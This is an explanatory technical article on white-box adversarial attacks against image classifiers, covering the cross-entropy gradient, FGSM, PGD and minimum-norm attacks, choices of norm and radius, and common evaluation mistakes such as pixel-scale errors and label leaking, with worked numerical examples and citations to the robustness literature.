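# White-box adversarial attacks with projected gradient ascent, and why they reduce the accuracy of ordinary image classifiers to near zero

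## What a white-box attack on an image classifier is

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a search for a small change to an image that makes the classifier give the wrong label. The attack is white-box when the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and trained weights, and can therefore compute how the output responds to every pixel. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the change the perturbation, written δ. The attacker must keep the size of δ within a fixed radius ε, usually so small that a person sees no difference between the original and altered images.

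Classifiers trained in the usual way fail this test almost completely. In a typical case, reported in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), a standard network labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly and 0% of attacked ones. The search usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes as one of the de facto standard methods for testing robustness in computer vision.

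### From pixels to a label

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. Most results in this field come from two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has images of 32×32 pixels in 10 classes, such as cat, airplane and truck, so each image is a point with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and larger photographs, each with 150,528 coordinates at the common input size of 224×224 pixels.

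A neural network classifier passes this list through a series of layers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the standard description: a typical layer combines a matrix of weights, a list of biases and a simple non-linear function, and the last layer puts out one number per class. These raw scores are the logits, written z. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

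p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

Take a toy classifier with three classes and a picture of a cat. If the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the label is "cat". To measure how good that answer is, both training and attack need a single number, the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class y:

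CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

For the cat, the loss is 0.17. Suppose a change to the picture moves the logits to 2.5, 3 and 1. The probability of "cat" drops to 0.35, the loss rises to 1.05 and the predicted label becomes "dog".

For an attacker, raising the loss is usually a good proxy for the real goal of causing a wrong label, but a higher loss does not guarantee one. If the loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct class has more than half the probability, so the label must be right. If the loss is above the logarithm of the number of classes (about 2.30 for CIFAR-10), the correct class has less than an average share, so the label must be wrong. Between these values, the label depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes.

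### The gradient with respect to the image

Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over a set of labelled images. It uses the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule from the loss backwards, one layer at a time. At each layer, it computes the derivative of the loss with respect to that layer's weights and the derivative with respect to that layer's input, which it passes to the previous layer. The first layer's input is the image. An attacker needs the derivative with respect to the image, which ordinary training does not use. One forward pass and one backward pass compute it for all 3,072 or 150,528 coordinates at once.

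Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, wrote the result out for a small network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units (units that squash their input to between 0 and 1). Let g be the network's output, a_k the output of hidden unit k, v_ki the weight from input i to that unit, and w_k the weight from the unit to the output. Then

∂g/∂x_i = g(1 − g) Σ_k w_k a_k (1 − a_k) v_ki

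Each term in the sum corresponds to one path from input i through one hidden unit to the output. The formula contains every weight on these paths, so someone without the weights cannot evaluate it directly. The same is true of deep networks, which have many more paths.

For the cross-entropy loss, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the gradient with respect to the image in terms of the logits. Because the probabilities add up to 1, one can rearrange their expression into a more readable form:

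∇ₓCE = Σ_{i≠y} p_i (∇ₓz_i − ∇ₓz_y)

So a small step along this gradient raises the wrong logits relative to the correct one. The most probable wrong class, "dog" in the toy example, gets the most weight.

The contrast between training and attack now fits in two lines. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, put it roughly like this, with θ for the weights and Δ for the set of allowed perturbations:

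- training: minimise loss(θ, x, y) over θ, with the images fixed
- attack: maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in Δ, with the weights fixed

A naturally trained model is trained with the first line alone, on ordinary images and with no defence. An adversarially trained model is trained with the second line inside the first, so the training procedure makes a new attack on each image and then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked version correctly.

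### From spam filters to Auto-PGD

Research on such attacks predates deep learning's success with images. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates it to 2004, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen edits to a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. Biggio and Roli stress the earlier date because many later papers date the research to 2014.

The 2013 work by Biggio and colleagues already contains most of the later method. Its main target was software that detects malicious PDF files. The attacker tries to lower the score g(x) that marks a file as malicious, while keeping the altered file within a maximum distance of the original. The algorithm repeatedly steps against the gradient of the score until the score stops falling. If a step ends outside the permitted distance, the algorithm projects the point back onto the boundary. The work also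 includes a term that standard attacks on images omit. This term pulls the attacked file towards known harmless ones, to keep the search out of regions with no training data, where the score is unreliable.

In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) brought the problem to deep image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and coined the term "adversarial examples". They picked a wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation, in Euclidean length, that produced it while keeping all pixels between 0 and 1, rather than fixing a distance and doing as much damage as possible within it. They solved this approximately, using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the chosen label. On every network they studied, they found an adversarial example for every sample that was hard to tell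 apart from the original by eye.

The comparison with random noise in that paper shows that the direction of a change matters more than its size. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%.

L-BFGS is slow, and the next few years went into cheaper and then stronger searches:

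- 2014: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step along the sign of the gradient.
- 2016: the basic iterative method (BIM), from Alexey Kurakin and colleagues, repeats smaller steps of the same kind and clips the result to the permitted range.
- 2017: Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the repeated step as projected gradient descent, a standard tool for optimisation under constraints, and start it from many random points.
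- 2020: Auto-PGD, from Croce and Hein, adjusts its own step size according to the progress of the run.

The name "descent" can be confusing because the attack increases the loss, L. The term comes from optimisation, where the convention is to minimise. Mądry and colleagues describe their attack as projected gradient descent "on the negative loss function", and subtracting the gradient of −L from x is the same as adding the gradient of L. "Projected gradient ascent" is the more literal name, and Salvatore and colleagues use it for a closely related procedure that starts from random noise and increases the probability of a chosen class.

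Some attacks descend a loss instead. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label would naturally lower the cross-entropy computed for that label, so the formulas have a minus sign, as they do in Carlini and Wagner. If two papers use opposite signs, the reason may be that their losses refer to different labels, not that one paper has a mistake.

### White-box and black-box access

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most query the system and read its outputs. A gray-box attacker has knowledge somewhere between the two. A gradient attack needs only the architecture and the weights, because these determine the input gradient.

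Few real attackers have the weights of the system they want to fool, so the white-box assumption can look artificial. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, and describes a case in which investigators found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The people behind those pages had cropped, masked and blurred images without optimising anything.

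Evaluators assume white-box access anyway, for reasons given in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). Under Kerckhoffs' principle in computer security, designers assume that the adversary knows how the system works, because such secrets tend to leak. A classifier that is robust to a white-box attacker is also robust to a black-box attacker with the same permitted perturbations, but the reverse does not hold. Keeping the weights private is also weak protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model on the target's answers, attack the substitute using its gradients, and try the resulting images on the target.

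The other reason to study white-box attacks is that white-box access provides the best available way to measure what a classifier has learned, whether or not a real adversary would ever have that access. Random testing is very poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a billion trials. A search that follows the gradient looks for the worst case instead.

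### Why a low figure settles more than a high one

Evaluators want to know a model's robust accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius. A 3,072-coordinate image has too many possible perturbations to check one by one. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it in reasonable time for all cases. Evaluators therefore run an attack and report accuracy under attack, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly afterwards.

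The two possible outcomes for an image carry very different weight. If the attack finds a perturbation within the radius that changes the label, the question is closed for that image, because the altered image exists and anyone can feed it to the model. If the attack finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the attack may have been too weak. Hence

robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

for any attack whatever. Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack breaks 700 of those. Accuracy under attack is 25%. A second attack then breaks another 200, and the figure falls to 5%. The model was never more than 5% robust, and the 25% was a statement about the first attack. (Some papers report the attack success rate instead, the share of originally correct images that the attack breaks. Here it would be 900 out of 950, or about 95%. It equals one minus accuracy under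 attack only if the model made no errors to begin with.)

Researchers have often overestimated the robustness of classifiers because they tested them with weak attacks. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner later built better attacks that succeeded on 100% of images against the same defense. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes much of the reported progress in white-box robustness as illusory. Two years later, Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with one fixed set of attacks. In all but one case they obtained a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

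A stronger attack can barely lower an accuracy that is already near zero. Robust accuracy cannot be negative or exceed the accuracy under any one attack, so if an attack reduces accuracy to 0%, robust accuracy is also 0%. That result can be wrong only if the count was wrong, for instance because some perturbations exceeded the radius or the evaluator fed the images to the model incorrectly. The near-zero accuracy of naturally trained models under attack is therefore among the firmest findings in the field, while claims about defended models remain provisional.

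Accuracy under attack measures robustness only to the perturbations the evaluator allowed. Carlini and colleagues concede that a cap on the size of pixel changes is a narrow model of what real adversaries do, and that passing such a test does not guarantee safety against broader attacks. But they think a model that fails under tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the norm and radius used to limit the perturbations.

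## Setting the limit: norm, radius and pixel range

For an image x with correct label y, the attacker tries to solve this problem:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i

Here i indexes the pixel values. The first constraint keeps the change small, and the second keeps the result a valid image, with no pixel darker than black or brighter than white. The evaluator chooses the norm and the radius before running the attack, and depending on that choice, the same model's accuracy can fall anywhere between its ordinary value and zero.

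### What each norm permits

The norms in common use belong to one family:

‖δ‖_p = (Σ_i |δ_i|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the lp norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes. With p = 2 it is the Euclidean length, and as p goes to infinity it approaches the largest single change. The images reached by perturbations of norm at most ε form a "ball" around the original image. The l2 ball is round, the l∞ ball is a cube, and the l1 ball has sharp corners along the axes.

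- Under l∞, every value can move by up to ε at the same time. A change to one pixel uses up nothing that another pixel could have had, so the perturbation usually looks like faint noise over the whole picture.
- Under l2, the pixels share a budget of squared change. The attacker can make a large change to a few values or a small change to many.
- Under l1, the budget is the plain sum, so concentrating the change on a few values costs no more than spreading it out. Attacks in this norm tend to alter a few pixels heavily and leave the rest alone.

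(Some attacks use l0, which counts the altered pixels and ignores how far each one moves.)

### The usual radii

Croce and Hein ran their tests at radii that are now conventional for l∞ and l2. The table also gives the change per value, in levels, if the attacker uses the whole radius and changes every value by the same amount. One level is a single step on the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files.

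| Norm | CIFAR-10 radius | Spread evenly | ImageNet radius | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 8/255 | 8 levels | 4/255 | 4 levels |
| l2 | 0.5 | 2.3 levels | 3 | 2.0 levels |
| l1 | 12 | 1.0 level | not settled | – |

The l∞ values are the most firmly established, while the l2 and l1 radii used on ImageNet differ between papers. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021) uses an l2 radius of 3. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) uses an l2 radius of 2 and an l1 radius of 75. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models* (2021) also uses an l2 radius of 2, but its l1 radius is 255.

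Radii in different norms are not comparable as numbers. Suppose an attack uses the full l∞ allowance on every value of a CIFAR-10 image. The Euclidean length of that change is

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74

which is about three and a half times the usual l2 radius. For ImageNet the same sum gives √150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 6.09, about twice the usual radius of 3. This doesn't make the l∞ test strictly harder, though. A change of 0.5 to a single value is within the l2 limit for CIFAR-10 but sixteen times too large for the l∞ limit. An l2 radius also means less per pixel as images get larger. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, compared ImageNet models with different input sizes, so they divided the l2 length by the square root of the number of values.

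An l∞ radius above 0.5 is too large to make sense when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues point out that it lets an attacker turn any image uniformly grey, because mid-grey is never more than 0.5 away from any pixel value. A classifier can give that grey image only one label, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. Mądry and colleagues were responding to a paper that had reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7 after testing only with FGSM.

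### Mistakes with pixel values

An ε stated on one pixel scale is easily applied on another by mistake. Mądry and colleagues use two scales in the same paper, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixels from 0 to 1, and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, with pixels from 0 to 255. On the 0-to-1 scale, the CIFAR-10 limit is about 0.03, so the MNIST limit is nearly ten times larger even though it is written as a smaller number.

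Networks also differ in the scale of their inputs. According to *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (2021), the largest change to a pixel value is 2.0 for the ImageNet network Inception v3 and 255 for two others, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. An evaluator who uses ε = 8/255 for all three allows half the intended change on Inception v3 and only about a thirtieth of one pixel level on the other two. A limit that tight could make even a naturally trained network look robust. Setting ε = 8 on images scaled from 0 to 1 is the reverse mistake, and it removes the limit altogether.

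A subtler error is to apply a limit meant for raw pixels to normalised ones. Many networks take inputs normalised by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch software library, uses standard deviations of 0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.2010 for CIFAR-10. Dividing by roughly 0.2 multiplies distances by about five, so a limit of 8/255 on the raw pixels corresponds to about 0.156 on the normalised ones. Applying 8/255 to the normalised values instead limits the change in the raw pixels to only about 1.6/255.

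*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) converts the radius to match normalised inputs, while the SecML-Torch tutorial puts the normalisation step inside the model so that the attack only handles raw pixels. The second option seems safer, particularly for l2, because dividing the three channels by different numbers distorts the l2 ball slightly, and no single converted radius describes the result exactly.

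This mistake can go unnoticed with a naturally trained model. Dong and colleagues found that iterated attacks on one such CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-56, needed a median l∞ change of only 0.002 to 0.003. The mistaken limit of 1.6/255 is about 0.006, so most images would still be misclassified and the result would look normal. For an adversarially trained network in the same study, the median was 0.030 to 0.040, so the mistake would make accuracy under attack look far too high.

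Ignoring the pixel range can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is. If the evaluator feeds out-of-range values straight to the network, some of the apparent successes are not valid images. If the evaluator clips the values only at the end, the perturbation shrinks. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) describes this problem for random-noise attacks, which then use only part of their budget.

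For l∞, the two constraints are easy to combine, because each altered value must lie between max(0, x_i − ε) and min(1, x_i + ε). They are harder to combine for l1, where the usual CIFAR-10 radius is twelve times the full range of a single value and much of the ball lies outside the set of valid images. Earlier l1 attacks projected the point onto the ball and then clipped it to the pixel range. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, proved that this order can leave the point closer to the original than necessary, so the attack cannot reach parts of the allowed set. Enforcing both constraints together strengthened the attacks in almost every comparison they ran, and they concluded that earlier work had overestimated l1 robustness.

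Finally, the attack computes continuous pixel values, but common image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, and *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) warns that rounding can restore the correct label. This matters mainly for very small perturbations. Carlini and Wagner report that rounding rarely affects FGSM at ε = 0.1, but their own attacks make much smaller changes, so they round every result before counting it as a success. When rounding spoils an attack, they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time, and this search never failed. In an extreme case, they fooled Inception v3 by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

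Rounding can also push a perturbation past the limit. An l∞ radius of 8/255 is safe because it is a whole number of levels and the original pixel values are too. Some papers use 0.031 instead, which is 7.9 levels, so a full-sized change rounds up to 8 and slightly exceeds the radius. Under l2, rounding can add up to √3,072 × 0.5/255 ≈ 0.11 to the length of a CIFAR-10 perturbation, about a fifth of the usual radius. It is sensible to measure the final perturbations and report their sizes next to the nominal radius, as *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) does in three norms.

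### Asking for the nearest mistake instead

An attacker can also leave ε open and ask how close the nearest mistake is:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to: the model mislabels x + δ, and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, from fixed-budget attacks, which work within a preset radius. PGD is a fixed-budget attack. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) explains why the minimum-norm problem is harder. A fixed-budget attack follows the gradient of a loss inside a simple convex set. A minimum-norm attack has to satisfy a constraint on the predicted label, which jumps from right to wrong and so has no gradient to follow.

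The L-BFGS attack avoided this difficulty with its weighted sum of size and loss, and Carlini and Wagner refined the idea. They minimise

‖δ‖_p + c · f(x + δ)

where f is a function that falls to zero or below exactly when the model gives the label the attacker wants. If the constant c is too small, the perturbation stays tiny and the label doesn't change. If c is too large, the attack reaches the wrong label but goes further than it had to. They look for the smallest c that works by repeated bisection. To keep the pixels valid, they write x + δ as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and optimise w freely. The cost can be high: when comparing versions of f, they tried 20 values of c per attack and ran 10,000 steps for each.

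DeepFool, a faster attack for the l2 norm, treats the network as linear around the current image. Under this approximation the boundaries between classes are flat, so a formula gives the shortest step to the nearest one. The attack takes that step, recomputes the approximation at the new point and repeats until the label changes. Matyasko and Chau note that DeepFool stops at the first success and does not enforce the pixel range, so the perturbation it finds may not be the smallest valid one.

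PGD still takes less computation if the evaluator needs only one radius. It has to run again for each additional radius, whereas one run of a minimum-norm attack covers them all.

### Accuracy as a curve

The two problems are linked by a simple identity. Let d(x) be the distance from an image to the nearest valid image that the model mislabels, and set d(x) = 0 if the model already gets x wrong. The model labels x correctly under every perturbation within ε exactly when d(x) > ε. Over N test images, therefore,

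robust accuracy at ε = (number of images with d(x) > ε) / N

If five images have l∞ distances of 0, 0.002, 0.004, 0.02 and 0.05 to their nearest misclassified inputs, robust accuracy is 80% at ε = 0, 40% at 2/255 (about 0.008) and 20% at 8/255 (about 0.031). Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call the plot of robust accuracy against ε the robustness–perturbation curve. An attack may miss the nearest misclassified input and return one further away, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

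Accuracy at one radius can be a poor guide to accuracy at others. Dong and colleagues' ResNet-56 has 0.0% accuracy at 8/255 under iterated attacks, but so would a network whose every image failed at just under 8/255. The median distance shows that the typical image fails at about a tenth of that radius or less. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues holds up well at ε = 0.3, the radius used in its training, but its accuracy drops sharply at slightly larger radii.

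Curves for different models can also cross. In tests by Dong and colleagues, the defence TRADES beat standard adversarial training at ε = 0.05 and lost to it at 0.15. Scionis and colleagues found that such reversals are common. When they moved the radius away from its conventional value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by five or more places in the l2 ranking. A claim that one defence is more robust than another may therefore hold only near the radius tested.

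### Are norm balls the right test?

The standard objection is that these limits match neither human perception nor real attackers. Carlini and Wagner agree that no distance metric perfectly measures what looks similar to people. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, yet it can change thousands of values by far more than 4/255. An l2 radius of 3 allows nine values to go from zero to full brightness, which may leave visible specks. Real attackers, like those behind the phishing pages NIST describes, have no reason to stay within either limit.

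In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) call robustness to small norm-bounded changes "necessary but not sufficient". They list alternatives that may be closer to perception, such as spatial distortions, colour changes and perturbations to a neural network's internal representation of the image.

Defenders of norm balls reply that they make the test precise. Mądry and colleagues, who also want better measures of perceptual similarity, argue that once the set of allowed perturbations is exact, a small loss everywhere in the set guarantees that no attack within it can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Precision also makes failures easy to judge. Croce and colleagues use radii that researchers chose so that the true label stays the same throughout the ball, so any change from a correct label to another one is the model's error.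 This argument gets weaker as the radius grows. Mądry and colleagues concede that at an l2 radius of 4.5 some of their altered digits could confuse a person, so a wrong label there is much weaker evidence of a flaw in the model.

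## One gradient step: the fast gradient sign method

The simplest white-box attack computes the gradient once and takes the largest step that the radius allows. For the l∞ norm, this attack is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

### Deriving the step

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the original image. The derivation treats the loss as if it were a linear function of the pixels:

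L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + gᵀδ, where gᵀδ = Σ_i g_i δ_i

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise gᵀδ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. This easier problem has an exact solution in each norm.

- Under l∞, the pixel values do not share a budget, so each term of the sum is a separate problem. The term g_i δ_i is largest when δ_i has size ε and the same sign as g_i. The solution is δ = ε · sign(g), which is FGSM, and the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁.
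- Under l2, gᵀδ is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the best δ points straight along the gradient. The solution is δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, with a predicted rise of ε‖g‖₂.
- Under l1, each unit of change spent on value i buys a rise of |g_i|. The attacker therefore spends the whole budget on the single value k with the largest |g_k|, and the predicted rise is ε‖g‖∞. If several values tie for the largest, any split among them does equally well, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out.

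In each case the gain is ε times a norm of the gradient, the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. The dual of lp is lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so l1 and l∞ are duals of each other and l2 is its own dual. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) gives a short proof for any norm.

Suppose an image has three grey pixels, its gradient is g = (6, −3, 2), and ε is 0.1 in every norm.

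| Norm | Perturbation δ | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 × (6 + 3 + 2) = 1.1 |
| l2 | (0.086, −0.043, 0.029) | 0.1 × √(36 + 9 + 4) = 0.7 |
| l1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 |

The l∞ step changes the third pixel as much as the first, although the loss is three times as sensitive to the first. An attacker who kept the gradient's proportions, and scaled it until the largest change was 0.1, would use (0.1, −0.05, 0.033) and get a rise of only about 0.82. Choosing the three signs at random would give an average rise of zero. (With 3,072 pixel values the l∞ sum has far more terms, which is where the argument from the number of pixels begins.)

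The dual norm also gives a rough estimate of the radius the attacker needs. The toy cat picture had a loss of 0.17, and its label could not change until the loss passed 0.69. If its gradient had an l1 norm of 11, as here, the attacker would need an ε of at least 0.52/11 ≈ 0.047, provided the linear approximation held that far. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) uses the same reasoning to compare how vulnerable different images are.

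The sign function makes the size of each pixel's change independent of the gradient's overall scale, unless a coordinate of the gradient is exactly zero, in which case the usual convention leaves that pixel alone. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) prints the FGSM formula without the sign function, as x + ε·g. Taken literally, that formula would change the first pixel of the example by 0.6, six times the limit. It would change almost nothing in an image that the model classifies with great confidence, because the gradient there is tiny.

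Under l∞, the perturbation still solves the linear problem after clipping to the pixel range, because each value moves as far as it can in the right direction. The l1 step changes only one pixel, so if that pixel is already white and the step would brighten it, clipping removes the entire perturbation.

### A model for which one step is enough

For logistic regression with two classes, FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the l∞ ball, not just an approximation to it. Write the label y as +1 or −1 and define the margin

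m = y(wᵀx + b)

where w holds the weights and b is a constant. The model is right when m is positive, and its loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), which always rises as m falls. A perturbation changes the margin by y·wᵀδ, which is exactly linear in δ. So the attacker lowers the margin most with δ = −ε·y·sign(w), and the new margin is m − ε‖w‖₁.

The loss is curved, so the predicted rise ε‖g‖₁ is not exact, but the true rise is at least that large because this loss is convex. No other perturbation of the allowed size raises the loss more, and the attack makes the classifier mislabel every image whose margin is below ε‖w‖₁. Accuracy under attack therefore equals robust accuracy, which is almost never true of deep networks.

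*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that a logistic regression model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25. Apart from clipping, every 3 gets the same perturbation and every 7 gets its negative, because the pattern depends only on the signs of the weights. A person would not readily connect this pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

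### The first results on networks

The paper's larger claim was that deep networks are linear enough for the same method to work. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Maxout networks, which performed well at the time, use units that output the largest of several linear functions. Both kinds of unit compute functions made of straight pieces, which makes networks easier to train. If the pieces are long compared with ε, the linear approximation should be good.

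The paper reports these error rates under FGSM:

| Model | Images | ε | Error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier with no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Neither radius is directly comparable with the 8/255 now usual for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, 0.25 is about 64/255, eight times as large. The paper's justification is that people can still read the digits, because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank. The CIFAR-10 radius applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so ε = 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation. Raw CIFAR-10 pixels on the 0-to-1 scale have a standard deviation of about 0.2 by the SecML-Torch figures, so the equivalent radius would be about 0.04, or 10/255. This conversion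 assumes that the preprocessing only shifted and rescaled the values. If it also mixed neighbouring pixels, no single raw-pixel radius would be equivalent.

A control experiment in the same paper supports the view that the direction of the step causes the errors. Training a maxout network on digits with random noise of +ε or −ε added to each pixel barely protected it against FGSM, which still caused an error rate of 86.2%. Random noise has an average dot product of zero with any gradient, so a network can learn to tolerate it without being trained on the most harmful perturbation.

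High error rates like these show that the networks are not robust, but they are weaker evidence that the networks are close to linear. FGSM succeeds if it crosses the nearest decision boundary at any point, and even a perturbation far from the best one can do that.

### Why a larger radius barely helps on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that FGSM gave an error rate of about 63–69% on ImageNet for radii ε from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. A sixteenfold increase in ε changed the error rate by only about six percentage points, and the model still classified roughly a third of the images correctly. If the loss were linear, the gain from FGSM would grow in proportion to ε.

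One variant of the attack takes a single step towards the class that the network considers least likely, rather than away from the correct class. Against a naturally trained Inception v3 network with 78.4% accuracy on unmodified images, it left 30.8% accuracy at ε = 2, 27.2% at both 4 and 8, and 29.5% at 16. Robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. The attack at 16 must therefore have missed adversarial examples that the attack at 8 found. This can happen because a single full-sized step tests only a point at the edge of the allowed set, and none of the points closer to the original image.

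The images that were still classified correctly were not robust either. When Kurakin and colleagues took many small steps towards the least likely class, within the same limit of 16, accuracy fell to 0.7%.

The explanation is curvature. A better approximation to the loss has a second-order term:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the image changes. Doubling ε doubles the linear term but quadruples the quadratic term, so the linear approximation gets worse as the radius grows. Piecewise linear networks have kinks rather than smooth curvature, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that the approximation error also grows with perturbation size in these networks.

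The three-pixel example shows how much loss FGSM can miss by using only the gradient at the original image. That gradient is (6, −3, 2), so FGSM raises the first and third pixels and lowers the second. Suppose that halfway along the step the gradient changes to (5, −2, −4), and treat it as constant over each half. The first half of the step raises the loss by 0.05 × 11 = 0.55. The second half keeps raising the third pixel, which now lowers the loss, so it adds only 0.05 × (5 + 2 − 4) = 0.15. An attacker who recomputed the gradient at the halfway point would lower the third pixel instead, and the second half would also add 0.55.

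Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, measured how far this happens on a naturally trained Inception v3. The perturbation from one step and the perturbation from an iterated attack had an average cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. That is well above chance, since two random sign patterns over 150,000 values would typically have a cosine within a few thousandths of zero. But it is a long way from what a linear loss would produce. The single step also reached only about 19% of the loss that the iterated attack reached. (The paper's wording is "within 19% of the optimum loss", which suggests a much better result, but the same ratio falls to 7% for a network that the paper describes as harder to linearise, so it must be the share achieved.)

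Their error rates at ε = 16/256 follow the same pattern. One step towards the least likely class caused 69.6% error, and two smaller steps caused 86.3%. More surprisingly, an attack that used half the allowed perturbation on a random step, then computed the gradient and used the other half, caused 80.0%. The random step helped because the gradient at the original image was a poor guide compared with the gradient a short distance away.

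Mądry and colleagues report that at small radii the loss is often linear enough for FGSM and PGD to find similar perturbations. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, however, FGSM leaves naturally trained networks with far more accuracy than an iterated attack does.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues also trained Inception v3 on FGSM images to try to make it robust. The trained network classified 76.6% of ordinary images correctly and 88.7% of images attacked with FGSM at ε = 8, so the attack cut the error rate by about half, when a working attack should raise it.

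*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* defines label leaking as what happens when a network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies a corresponding one made without it. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so the pattern of plus and minus signs in the perturbation depends on that label. The pattern is also simple and predictable because it comes from one gradient at a known point. A network that sees such patterns throughout training can learn to recognise them and use them to identify the correct label.

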